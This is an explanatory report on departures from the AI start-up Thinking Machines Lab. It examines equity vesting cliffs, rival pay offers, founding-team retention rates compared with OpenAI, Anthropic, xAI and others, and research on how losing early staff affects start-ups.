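Weng's health explanation is compatible with her quick move to OpenAI. Her complaint was about the demands of being a cofounder, who is responsible for the whole company and can't easily hand that over while ill. A research job at a much larger company could be easier to live with, even in a competitive field. Ramesh makes a similar argument and describes the new job as having clearer boundaries, although this is the reporter's interpretation, not Weng's. Her message explains her choice of OpenAI less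 well than her wish to stop being a cofounder. The work itself may have attracted her, since recursive self-improvement is one of the most closely watched areas of AI research.

Weng's account also exposed her to discussion of her health and questions about her new job. She could have avoided both by giving "personal reasons", as the company did for Tulloch, which makes her account more believable than the usual farewell.

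The dates in Weng's account also suggest that the earlier exits may have helped to cause hers. The period of illness she described began seven months before late July, in late December, so it covers the January exits and all the known departures of February and March. In that time the company lost two of its remaining cofounders and at least seven other members of the founding team while it was trying to finish its first model. Weng didn't blame the departures, at least in the passages that the press quoted. Still, the people who remained must have taken over some of the work, and only three cofounders were left to share the leadership.

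## Pay offers and the one-year wait for shares

Four unnamed sources told Business Insider that the departures had two main causes: enormous offers from rivals and the "one-year cliff". The cliff is the date on which most start-up employees come to own the first part of their equity, so somebody with a good outside offer has a reason to wait for it and much less reason to stay afterwards. The dates fit this explanation fairly well for five to eight of the 13 people, but not for Andrew Tulloch, who left first.

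### How vesting works

Vesting is the gradual process by which employees come to own their equity. The usual schedule lasts four years and includes a one-year cliff, according to DLA Piper's *Vesting terms that make sense* (2025), a law firm's guide for founders. It works like this:

1. The clock starts on the employee's first day of work, which may be months before or after the company's public launch.
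2. Nothing vests for twelve months. Anyone who resigns or loses their job in that time gets no equity.
3. On the first anniversary, a quarter of the grant vests at once.
4. Each month after that, another forty-eighth vests, until the employee owns the whole grant after four years.

An employee who leaves after two years keeps half the grant and the other half goes back to the company, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). DLA Piper justifies the cliff on the grounds that someone who leaves within months has probably cost the company more in training than they contributed, and that the company needs the equity to attract a replacement. Shad (2026), in *How VC and PE vesting schedules compare*, found a cliff in close to 90% of first grants to ordinary staff, using data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups.

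An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $2 and the share is now worth $10, the option is worth $8. If the share falls to $1, using the option that day would gain the employee nothing, while a share would still be worth $1. Most start-ups give employees options, according to Carta's *Startup Equity Cheatsheet Who Gets What Ownership*, and some older private companies give stock units, which become shares the employee doesn't have to buy.

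Someone whose options have vested therefore doesn't own the shares until they pay the exercise price, and they may owe tax before they can sell any. People who leave usually have a limited time to decide whether to exercise their options. Business Insider's headline refers to "stock options", but the article mostly uses "equity" and "shares", so it isn't certain whether the founding team had options or shares.

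Shares in a private company are also harder to sell. An employee of Meta can sell vested shares on the stock exchange the same day, but private shares have no public market, the company usually limits who may buy them, and outside buyers know little about its finances. Apart from a sale of the company or a stock market listing, the main opportunity to sell is a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from many employees at once. Tender offers have become regular at larger private companies, according to the Carta newsletter that carried *At AI startups, a bigger salary doesn't mean bigger equity* (Neville, 2026), but employees can't count on one because the company has to arrange it.

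Kahn and Goldman argue that this puts young laboratories at a disadvantage. Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large equity packages that vest unusually fast, so recruits can sometimes sell their shares within months. A researcher at Thinking Machines Lab who completed the one-year wait in early 2026 probably owned shares that were worth a lot on paper but were hard to sell.

### An invented example

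The sizes of the founding team's grants aren't public, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer receives a grant worth $40 million when the company is worth $12 billion, with four-year vesting and a one-year cliff. She owns none of it until the end of her first year, when $10 million vests. After that, about $0.83 million vests each month.

Just after the cliff, a rival offers her $50 million a year. She keeps the first $10 million whether she stays or leaves, so it doesn't affect her choice. Over the remaining three years, staying would bring her another $30 million in equity at the current valuation, and leaving would bring her $150 million. Staying would pay as much only if the company's value rose fivefold, to $60 billion.

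| Valuation of the company | Three more years of vesting | Three years at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $30 million | $150 million |
| $40 billion | $100 million | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $125 million | $150 million |
| $60 billion | $150 million | $150 million |

Thinking Machines Lab was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion in January 2026 and later held talks at about $40 billion. In the example, even a funding round at either valuation wouldn't have been enough to match the offer.

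The calculation leaves out several things, most of which make staying look worse:

- **Dilution.** When a company issues new shares to investors, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. If it sold another sixth of itself, as in the 2025 seed round, the valuation needed would rise from $60 billion to $72 billion.
- **Exercise price.** If the grant consisted of options with an exercise price equal to the shares' current value, she would have to pay $30 million to buy them. They would have to be worth $180 million to leave her with $150 million, which also means a valuation of $72 billion. People who joined before the seed round probably had a much lower exercise price, so this matters less for the founding team.
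- **Risk.** If she thinks there is an even chance that the shares will end up worthless, the company would have to reach $120 billion in the good case for the average to match the offer. A rival's package can also disappoint if it consists partly of stock.
- **Tax.** The amount depends on whether she has shares or options and on when she sells, so it could favour either side.

Suppose the rival in the example instead makes its offer during her first year, and the job must start at once. Each month she waits costs her about $4.2 million in pay from the rival, and reaching the cliff gains her $10 million, so waiting is worth it only if the cliff is less than about ten weeks away.

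An engineer with a tenth of that grant would gain $1 million by reaching the cliff. If he has an offer of $1.5 million a year and his current salary is $450,000, each month of waiting costs him less than $90,000, so he should wait even if he has been there for only a few weeks. The cliff therefore gives people with ordinary offers a much stronger incentive to stay than it gives the few whom Meta wanted most. A rival can weaken that incentive by paying recruits for the equity they give up, or by letting them start later.

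### What rivals reportedly offered

The evidence about pay is best for salaries and worst for the offers that got the most attention.

US employers who sponsor certain work visas must tell the Department of Labor what they will pay. Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. — H-1B Visa Sponsorship Data* (2026) lists 12 such filings by the company between December 2024 and September 2025. Nine of the salaries were between $450,000 and $550,000, and the other three ranged from about $172,000 to $300,000. One filing was for an unnamed cofounder, whose $450,000 salary was the median. Shibu's *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec* (2025) describes four salaries that match the four earliest in the list.

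The company advertised similar pay. Business Insider found a range of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers on the company's careers page. *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab*, a job board run by the investor Andreessen Horowitz, gives the same range for an engineer working on the lab's computing systems. These figures are all base salaries, without equity or bonuses. They are high by most standards, but they suggest the company was relying on equity to keep its best-known researchers.

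Sam Agre, a cofounder of the recruiting firm People In AI, told Business Insider that he had been sending the company's employees LinkedIn messages with subject lines offering $1.5 million in cash "and up". That is more than three times the top advertised salary for an engineer. He said he resorted to these messages because the company's rank-and-file staff were so hard to recruit. The subject lines were advertisements, and Agre didn't say that anyone had accepted. His account is good evidence that demand for the staff was high, and some evidence that most of them were staying.

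The figures for the founding team are far larger. Business Insider reports that some offers reached "well into nine figures", meaning hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. Its source is one person who had left the company and compared notes with others. That person, who said "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down", presumably knew their own offer exactly and the others only from conversation. People who compare offers may exaggerate, or quote the most a package could be worth instead of the guaranteed amount.

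Other reports make offers of this size believable. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025) describes packages from Meta, Google and Anthropic that can be worth $100 million or more. Sam Altman said that Meta had tried to attract OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. As Meta's competitor, Altman had reasons to make its methods look extravagant, but he also had reasons not to tell his own staff how much they could earn elsewhere. A few members of the founding team seem likely to have received nine-figure offers, but nothing published suggests that all 13 did.

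Murati could hardly have matched them in cash. Paying each of the 42 members of the founding team $50 million a year would cost $2.1 billion a year, slightly more than the seed round. Paying 150 employees $1.5 million each would cost $225 million a year. The company could probably have afforded that for a while, although it also had to pay for computing power. It could mainly counter an offer to one of its stars by promising that its shares would rise.

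#### Tulloch's $1.5 billion

The largest figure comes from Meta's offer to Tulloch. Jin and Hagey reported in August 2025 that the package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Spread evenly, that is at most $250 million a year.

Meta's spokesman called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising, but he didn't give a different figure. The Journal's sources also said that the total depended on the stock, so the two sides may have disagreed mostly about whether a best case is a fair description of an offer. Meta probably did make a very large offer, but $1.5 billion is a poor estimate of what it was worth.

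Tulloch turned that offer down. Meta did not disclose his pay when he joined in October, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that he had left "with a compensation package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years", but that figure is for the earlier offer, which he refused. He may have accepted more, less or about the same.

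Tulloch left Meta after about 11 months, or 15% of the term of a six-year package. Unless Meta paid a large part in advance, he probably received only a small fraction of whatever it had promised. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported in September 2026 that he was leaving after waiting for Meta to launch its new AI models and its assistant, Muse. According to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal reported the next day that he was joining Anthropic.

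### Whether the dates fit the cliff

Business Insider reasons that the company launched a little over a year before the article, so many early employees had recently completed the one-year wait for shares. This is roughly right, but each person's year started on their own first day. The company was already hiring before its launch on 18 February 2025. The visa filings include one for a cofounder in December 2024 and one for a member of technical staff in January 2025.

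Tulloch's dates are the clearest problem for the explanation, because he left well before any one-year cliff. He became a cofounder in January 2025, according to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*. About nine months later, on 10 October, he told colleagues he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise*.

Tulloch may not have had a cliff. Founders' shares typically vest monthly or quarterly over four to five years, while the one-year cliff applies to most other employees, according to another law firm's guide, WilmerHale's *Vesting terms that make sense*. Shad found that only 55% of first grants to start-up executives had a cliff. If Tulloch's shares vested monthly over four years from January, he kept a little under a fifth of them. If he did have a cliff, he left about three months before reaching it and lost all his shares. Leaving would still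 have made financial sense if Meta's offer was as large as the one in the invented example, where waiting was worthwhile only if the cliff was less than about ten weeks away.

The table sets out the other dates. Joshua Gross is the only one of the later leavers whose starting month is public.

| Who left | When | Time at the company | Does it fit a one-year cliff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulloch | October 2025 | About 9 months | No |
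| Zoph and Metz | January 2026 | Unknown, or 11 months if they started at launch | Possibly, if they had a cliff |
| Schoenholz and Guy | January 2026 | Unknown, or 11 months if they started at launch | Unclear |
| Parish, Gibson and Shpak | February 2026 | Unknown, or about 12 months if they started at launch | Yes, if they did |
| Gross | March 2026 | About 13 months | Yes |
| Chaplot | March 2026 | Unknown, or about 13 months if he started at launch | Yes, if he did |
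| Three unnamed people at Meta | By late April 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |

The January exits are the hardest to judge. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz were cofounders, so they may have had monthly vesting like other founders. If they did have a one-year wait, it probably ended within weeks of their exit, before or after. Zoph had contacted Altman in October and might have chosen to wait for his shares before leaving, but Murati chose the date of his dismissal. Dismissed employees lose unvested equity, as do those who resign. It isn't public whether Zoph's first portion had vested by 14 January.

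Sam Schoenholz resigned the same day. If he started work at the launch, he left about five weeks before his first anniversary and gave up a quarter of his share grant. In that case the one-year cliff can't explain his timing, although OpenAI may have compensated him for the loss. If he started in early January, he left just after the cliff.

The five exits of February and March fit the one-year wait much better. Gross joined the founding team in February 2025, according to NDTV Profit, and started at Meta in March 2026. That timing is consistent with someone who had decided to leave but waited for the first portion of shares. If the three unnamed people also left between February and April, the pattern covers eight of the 13. Nobody is known to have left in November or December 2025, which also fits, since people close to the one-year mark have the most to lose by leaving early.

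#### Evidence from other companies

Research supports the idea that people time their exits around vesting. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) studied option owners across many vesting dates and estimated that the quit rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. The increase was larger for people with more valuable options, and it appeared only in voluntary departures. This is strong evidence that vesting caused the pattern, because employees choose when to quit but not when they are dismissed.

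They also estimated that people put off leaving by three to five months because of the options. With delays that short, vesting mostly changes when people leave. Some members of the founding team who left in February or March 2026 might have gone in the autumn of 2025 if they had already owned their first shares and had somewhere better to go.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found a larger effect among chief executives. A change in accounting rules led 723 companies to abolish the waiting periods on existing options all at once. The chief executives could then keep 33% more of their options if they left, and the share who left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21%. The timing of the change depended on each company's financial year, so the chief executives' own plans are unlikely to explain the result. Heads of large companies may respond differently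 from start-up engineers, but the study shows that unvested equity can keep people who would otherwise leave.

Carta's records are a closer match. Its *Employment tenure at startups* shows voluntary exits slowing towards the end of an employee's first year and then jumping at the one-year mark. The jump was smaller than Carta had expected from industry anecdotes. However, most start-up employees don't have a huge offer from Meta, and the end of the one-year wait for shares can lead people to leave only if they already want to.

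#### Other explanations for the same dates

The cluster of departures in February and March doesn't prove that the cliff was responsible, because those months also came right after the January exits and during a difficult funding round. Departures can cause more departures. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a company whose prospects get worse each time a skilled employee leaves, which gives the others a reason to follow.

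In their model, vesting equity partly protects against this, because the people who stay get more when others leave. If leavers give up unvested shares equal to 3% of the company and the company cancels them, everyone else's shares represent about 3% more of it. But if investors value the company 10% lower without those people, the ones who stayed are still worse off. They also lose the benefit if the company uses the returned shares to hire replacements, which DLA Piper gives as one reason for having a cliff.

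Both explanations probably apply to Thinking Machines Lab. The January exits gave the remaining staff a reason to worry about their shares, and many of them completed the one-year wait within weeks. The public dates aren't enough to separate the two effects.

The people who joined after the launch, at least 13 of the 42, offer a better test. Most had probably joined by the summer of 2025, so they would have reached their cliffs between March and about August 2026. If the cliff were a strong reason to leave, some of them should have left during those months. The only departures the press has reported since May are those of Lilian Weng, who left about 17 months after the launch, and Rafael Rafailov, whose departure date and place on the founding list are uncertain. This counts somewhat against the cliff as a main cause, although less famous employees could have left without being reported.

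The one-year wait for shares therefore explains when several people left better than it explains why they wanted to leave. The more likely reasons are large pay offers and the disagreements over the company's direction and other matters that those who left and their colleagues described.

### Changes to vesting since 2025

Some of the laboratories competing for these people have shortened or abolished the wait. OpenAI cut its wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Fidji Simo, who announced the change, said it was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without worrying about being dismissed before they received any equity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) attributes the news to a Wall Street Journal report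 based on unnamed sources, and the other accounts rely on the same report.

xAI made a similar change in the late summer of 2025. It had been losing senior staff and was finding it hard to persuade candidates even to come to an interview. People involved in its hiring said that candidates accepted more of its offers after the change, according to HR Grapevine. This is suggestive, but xAI could have improved its offers in other ways at the same time.

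Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, gave a more commercial reason for OpenAI's decision. For a company in its position, missing out on a top researcher is a bigger risk than letting someone leave with a lot of money after six months. OpenAI's equity is also much easier to sell than most start-ups' equity, so vesting from the first day is worth more to a recruit. Walker expected most start-ups to keep the cliff. He reported that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in a year, while the average start-up employee hired in 2025 got about half as many shares as one hired in 2022.

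OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue. In August it had given some of its top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. HR Grapevine reports that some technology investors have complained privately that such spending reduces their returns.

The December change came about a month before OpenAI hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. It meant that a researcher who left Thinking Machines Lab just after the cliff, keeping the first quarter of the old grant, could start earning shares at OpenAI immediately instead of waiting again. It also lets people who leave OpenAI within a year keep some of their new equity. Metz moved to Meta seven months later. He would have left with no new equity under a twelve-month cliff, but he kept some if he had the standard terms for new recruits.

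Dan Walter, an independent compensation consultant, told Business Insider that some people in his field want to lengthen the cliff to five years instead. He said that start-ups were keeping fewer of their staff than he had ever seen, partly because starting a company had become so easy.

A five-year cliff would probably have done little to keep the engineer in the invented example. After one year she would have no vested shares, and staying another four would bring her the whole $40 million. The rival would pay her $200 million over those four years, so the company's value would still have to rise fivefold for her shares to match the offer. The longer cliff would give her a strong reason to stay only near its end, when one more year would bring her $40 million in equity instead of the $10 million from the last year of an ordinary schedule.

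It would also make hiring much harder. Few researchers would wait five years for their first shares when OpenAI offered them from the first day, and the fear that Simo described, of losing a job before getting any equity, would last five times as long as under the usual cliff. Less drastically, start-ups can let a larger part of each grant vest in the later years, or give valued employees additional grants that start a new vesting period. Apple did something similar to the latter in early 2026, when it reportedly gave many of its hardware designers stock worth $200,000 to $400,000 each, vesting over four years. Grants of that size might help retain someone with an ordinary offer, but not someone offered $100 million or more.

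Thinking Machines Lab's *Compensation Partner*, a job listing that Business Insider dates to March 2026, seeks someone to "build the equity compensation framework" and design pay that will attract and keep highly sought-after staff. It offers $250,000 to $425,000 a year and says that standard pay benchmarks lag behind the market. Business Insider presents the job as a response to the departures, which seems likely given the month. However, the company had grown from 29 announced employees to well over 100 in a year and would have needed a proper pay system anyway. The listing also covers routine work such as advising managers on offers and promotions.

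## How the losses compare with other AI laboratories

Thinking Machines Lab lost members of its founding team faster than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic lost new recruits in the last published figures, but the gap with OpenAI is fairly small and may have closed by February 2027. The loss of cofounders is more unusual. Four of the five people Murati recruited as cofounders left within 17 months of the launch. xAI has lost a larger share of its cofounders, but over almost twice as long a period.

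### The loss as a yearly rate

Business Insider's count came out 15 months after the launch, when 29 of the 42 founding team members were still there. Other companies' figures cover one, two or four years, so comparing them requires an assumption about how departures are spread over time. The simplest is a steady pace, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining people leaves every month. On that assumption:

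- After 15 months, 29 ÷ 42 = 69% remain.
- After 12 months, 0.69 to the power of 12/15 = 74% remain, so about 26% leave per year.
- After 24 months, 0.69 to the power of 24/15 = 55% remain.

The yearly rate is probably a little too low, because at least 13 of the 42 joined after the launch and so had been there for less than 15 months. If they joined an average of four months after the launch, the rate rises to about 28%.

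The assumption of a steady pace is a bigger problem. Only one of the exits with a known date came before January 2026, and nine came between January and March. If departures had continued at that three-month rate, the company would have lost over 60% of the team in a year. Reasons for the cluster include the quarrel over Zoph and the end of the one-year wait for shares, neither of which recurs every few months.

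Departures also appear to have slowed since May. At the earlier pace, about four more people would have left by early December. The press has reported one certain departure, Lilian Weng's, and one possible one, Rafael Rafailov's. Nobody has published a new count, so there may be others. If Weng and perhaps Rafailov are the only additions to Business Insider's count of 13, and nobody else leaves before February 2027, the company will have kept 64% to 67% of its founding team two years after launch, well above the projected 55%.

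### Published retention rates

The press usually takes its retention rates for AI laboratories from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Its annual report on tech hiring found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire looked at 2023 and 2024 and left out xAI, which hadn't existed for the whole period. The Meta figure covers the entire company, because Meta's AI staff don't have a separate LinkedIn page.

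SignalFire's retention figures cover only people who had joined at least two years earlier. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* interprets this as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's dates. Other outlets have misstated the definition. Fortune (2025) described the 80% as covering employees "hired over the last two years", which would include new hires. In April 2026, The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "retains 67% of its researchers", but SignalFire counted staff in all kinds of jobs.

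The table converts SignalFire's rates to the same terms as the founding team's, again assuming a steady pace.

| Group | Still there after two years | Lost per year | Expected departures from a group of 42 in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 6.0 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 9.3 |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% | 10.2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab's founding team | 55% (projected) | 26% | 13 (actual) |

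Thinking Machines Lab therefore lost about four more people than it would have at OpenAI's rate, and more than twice as many as at Anthropic's. If the 42 had each decided independently, the chance of 13 or more leaving would have been about 12% at OpenAI's rate and about 1 in 500 at Anthropic's. The real chances are higher in both cases because people don't decide independently. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, for example, planned their move together. Losses this large could therefore fairly easily have happened at a company with OpenAI's usual turnover, but probably not at one with Anthropic's.

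SignalFire's groups also differ from the founding team in several ways:

- **Timing.** The people SignalFire followed had reached the end of their second year before Meta began its recruiting drive in 2025. The founding team faced much larger offers, so even a well-run laboratory would probably have lost more people.
- **Jobs.** SignalFire's figures include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff, whom rivals don't offer tens of millions of dollars. The founding team consisted largely of researchers and engineers whose names competitors already knew.
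- **Equity.** Early staff usually get larger stakes than later recruits and have more say in what the company does, which should make them more likely to stay.
- **Contracts.** Google DeepMind holds departing staff to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web. California, where Thinking Machines Lab is based, doesn't allow employers to enforce such clauses.

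Differences in timing and jobs would make the founding team's losses look worse than they should, while differences in equity would make them look better. The size of these effects is hard to estimate. Timing may matter most, because nine-figure offers like those reported at Thinking Machines Lab were almost unheard of when the people in SignalFire's groups were deciding whether to stay.

Anthropic's 80% also dates from when the company was much smaller. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock market filing. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, most of its staff are too new to count in any two-year rate. Semafor's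 *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly said that retention at AI start-ups in general is hard to judge because their staffs are small and their histories short.

SignalFire (2026) published no retention rates for individual laboratories in this year's edition, but it reported attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta. If that is a yearly rate, as seems likely, about 83% would remain after two years. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that 52% of engineers at major technology companies stayed for four years, down from 59% in 2015. That is a loss of about 15% per year. Both studies cover established companies, and the 2025 study left out AI laboratories because their records were too short. A loss of 26% per year is therefore high compared with ordinary engineering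 jobs, but nobody has published a figure good enough to show whether it is high compared with other AI researchers since 2025.

### Cofounders and other named groups

Counting founders avoids some of these problems, because their names are public and outsiders can check who has left. But the founding teams are tiny, and some formed much earlier than others.

| Group | Left | As of | Time since the start |
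|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, besides Murati | 4 of 5 | July 2026 | 17 months |
| xAI, besides Musk | 11 of 11 | March 2026 | 32 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1 of 3 | June 2025 | About a year |
| H Company | 3 of 5 | January 2026 | Two to three years |
| OpenAI | 8 of 11 | September 2024 | Nearly nine years |
| Anthropic | 0 of 7 | Late 2026 | More than five years |

#### xAI

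Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 cofounders. Only three had left before January 2026. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* reports that the other eight left within three months, though its headline presents them as the whole group. Half of the founding team had left by 11 February, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left in the final week of March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

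xAI's record looked much better when the company was as old as Thinking Machines Lab was in May 2026. It launched in July 2023, so the same age would be October 2024. Christian Szegedy, one of the three early leavers, stayed until February 2025, so xAI can have lost at most two of its 11 cofounders by then. Thinking Machines Lab had lost three of five. This is a fairer comparison than the final totals, although rivals were also paying much less for researchers in 2024.

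The later xAI exits had causes that don't apply to Thinking Machines Lab. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with its own shares on 2 February 2026, and Musk then reorganised the laboratory several times. In March he said it "was not built right first time around". Jimmy Ba, who led research, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models. A takeover can push people out by changing their jobs, and it can make leaving easier to afford if it gives them shares in a company that is about to list on the stock market.

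More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models have also left since the takeover, including people the company laid off or fired, The Information reports, citing several people with knowledge of the moves. In November 2026 the group laid off around 60 more people from its image and video team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Calculating a retention rate from either number would require the size of the staff, and layoffs are weak evidence of whether people wanted to stay. At Thinking Machines Lab, Zoph is the only founding team member the company is known to have dismissed, and he had already been planning to leave.

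#### Safe Superintelligence and H Company

The closest parallel is probably Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Like Murati's company, it raised money at a very high valuation without a product, reaching $32 billion in April 2025. Meta tried to buy it and failed. In June 2025 Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* (He is a different person from Joshua Gross, who helped build Tinker.) Thinking Machines Lab was therefore not the only startup Meta approached, and the later exits from it don't necessarily mean that its staff were unusually unhappy. But the percentages are hard to compare, because Safe Superintelligence had only three cofounders, so one exit was a loss of 33% and a second would have made it 67%.

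Verdict also describes H Company, a French start-up that former Google DeepMind employees founded in 2023. It raised $220 million in its seed round and then lost three of its five cofounders, who cited "operational differences". Verdict attributes the exits to investors having too much control. Murati lost most of her cofounders even though she had the final say on her board, so limiting investors' control over the chief executive doesn't prevent disagreements among founders.

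Verdict chose both companies as examples of start-ups losing people. Laboratories whose founders have all stayed are less likely to appear in such articles, so a list built from press coverage will make founder departures look more common than they are.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had 11 cofounders in 2015. By September 2024, when Murati resigned, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were left, and Brockman was on leave, according to Gray's *The OpenAI talent exodus has become the joke of the moment*. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 14% of the remaining cofounders per year, but three of the eight who left (Andrej Karpathy, Sutskever and John Schulman) did so in 2024. OpenAI became the best-known AI company in the world while losing most of its founders, but it had years to replace them, compared with months for Thinking Machines Lab.

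Anthropic is the main exception. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing included all seven cofounders in the group that will control the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* names them. Together they hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

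The difference between none of seven and four of five is too large to attribute to luck, even in groups this small, but it is much harder to explain. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over a shared concern about safety, which may have held them together. They also own part of a company whose value has risen sharply, so they have had less reason to accept an outside offer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits the mission. He said in 2025 that several of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", TechRepublic reports. But he was recruiting at the time, which gave him a strong reason to credit the mission.

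#### Authors of famous papers

Two groups of authors are closer in size to the founding team, and rivals could find their names just as easily. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama, its open-weight model, had 14 authors, and only three still worked there by the summer of 2025, TechRepublic reports. The group shrank by 79% in about two and a half years, losing close to half of its remaining members per year. Google DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 had left by August 2026, or about 11% of those remaining per year.

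The founding team's 26% falls between the two papers' figures. Neither paper is a perfect comparison, because a paper's authors may include people who worked on it only briefly, while a founding team has agreed to build a company together. Still, the Llama authors worked for one of the richest companies in the world and left considerably faster than Murati's early staff.

### Losses at Google and Meta

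The AlphaFold2 count comes from the research firm Zeki Data. Nolan (2026) published the firm's figures in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, during a summer when several senior researchers left Google. In June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. In August, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found his own laboratory.

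Google called Dean's departure amicable and agreed to invest in Discovery Loop, according to Artvoice's *Jeff Dean Leaves Google After 27 Years To Launch An AI Startup*, so not all of these exits were defeats for the company. Nine well-known researchers are also a tiny fraction of Google's research staff, whereas a loss of nine people would be more than a fifth of Murati's founding team.

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of these reasons resemble the explanations for the exits at Thinking Machines Lab. Google lost people even though it has plenty of computing power and its shares are easy to sell, so fixing Thinking Machines Lab's weaknesses in those two areas wouldn't have been enough to keep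 everyone there.

Meta was also losing people while it hired from Thinking Machines Lab. It cut about 600 jobs in its AI research and infrastructure units in October 2025, The Next Web reports, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left the following month after 12 years. Axios reports that several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI.

Zeki also compared how many researchers and engineers each laboratory hired with how many it lost. In the third quarter of 2026, Google DeepMind hired about two for every one who left, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. The 2025 figures were 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. This measure favours fast-growing companies, which can lose many people and still have a high ratio.

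Measured by hires per departure, a company can lose most of its cofounders and still look healthier than OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab is a good example. It grew from 29 people to about 150 by May 2026. If only the 13 founding team members had left, it would have hired about 134 people in that time, or about ten for every departure. Its ratio would still be higher than OpenAI's 5.7 unless more than 25 people had left. The comparison is rough because Zeki counts only technical staff.

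Zeki's figures on where people went after leaving Google DeepMind make it slightly more likely that Business Insider's count missed someone. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and 40% elsewhere. In contrast, all 13 people Business Insider counted went to one of three companies. However, DeepMind is larger and has more academics, who may be more likely to return to universities or start companies.

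## What research says about start-ups that lose early staff

Start-ups that suddenly lose a founder usually do much worse for years afterwards, and losing an ordinary early employee does smaller but lasting damage. The best evidence comes from cases where the person died, mostly at companies far smaller and poorer than Thinking Machines Lab. It suggests that a typical early employee's exit hurt Murati's company less than it would hurt an average start-up, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a company loses 13 people to its rivals in about seven months.

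### Why economists study deaths

If Thinking Machines Lab does badly in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the departures were the cause, because nobody can observe how the company would have done if all 42 had stayed. It was already struggling to raise money when Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, and the three had been unhappy with its direction for months. The same problems could have caused both the exits and the bad results. Departures can also look less harmful than they are, because rivals make their biggest offers to the staff of promising companies, so a strong start-up may lose more people than a weak one.

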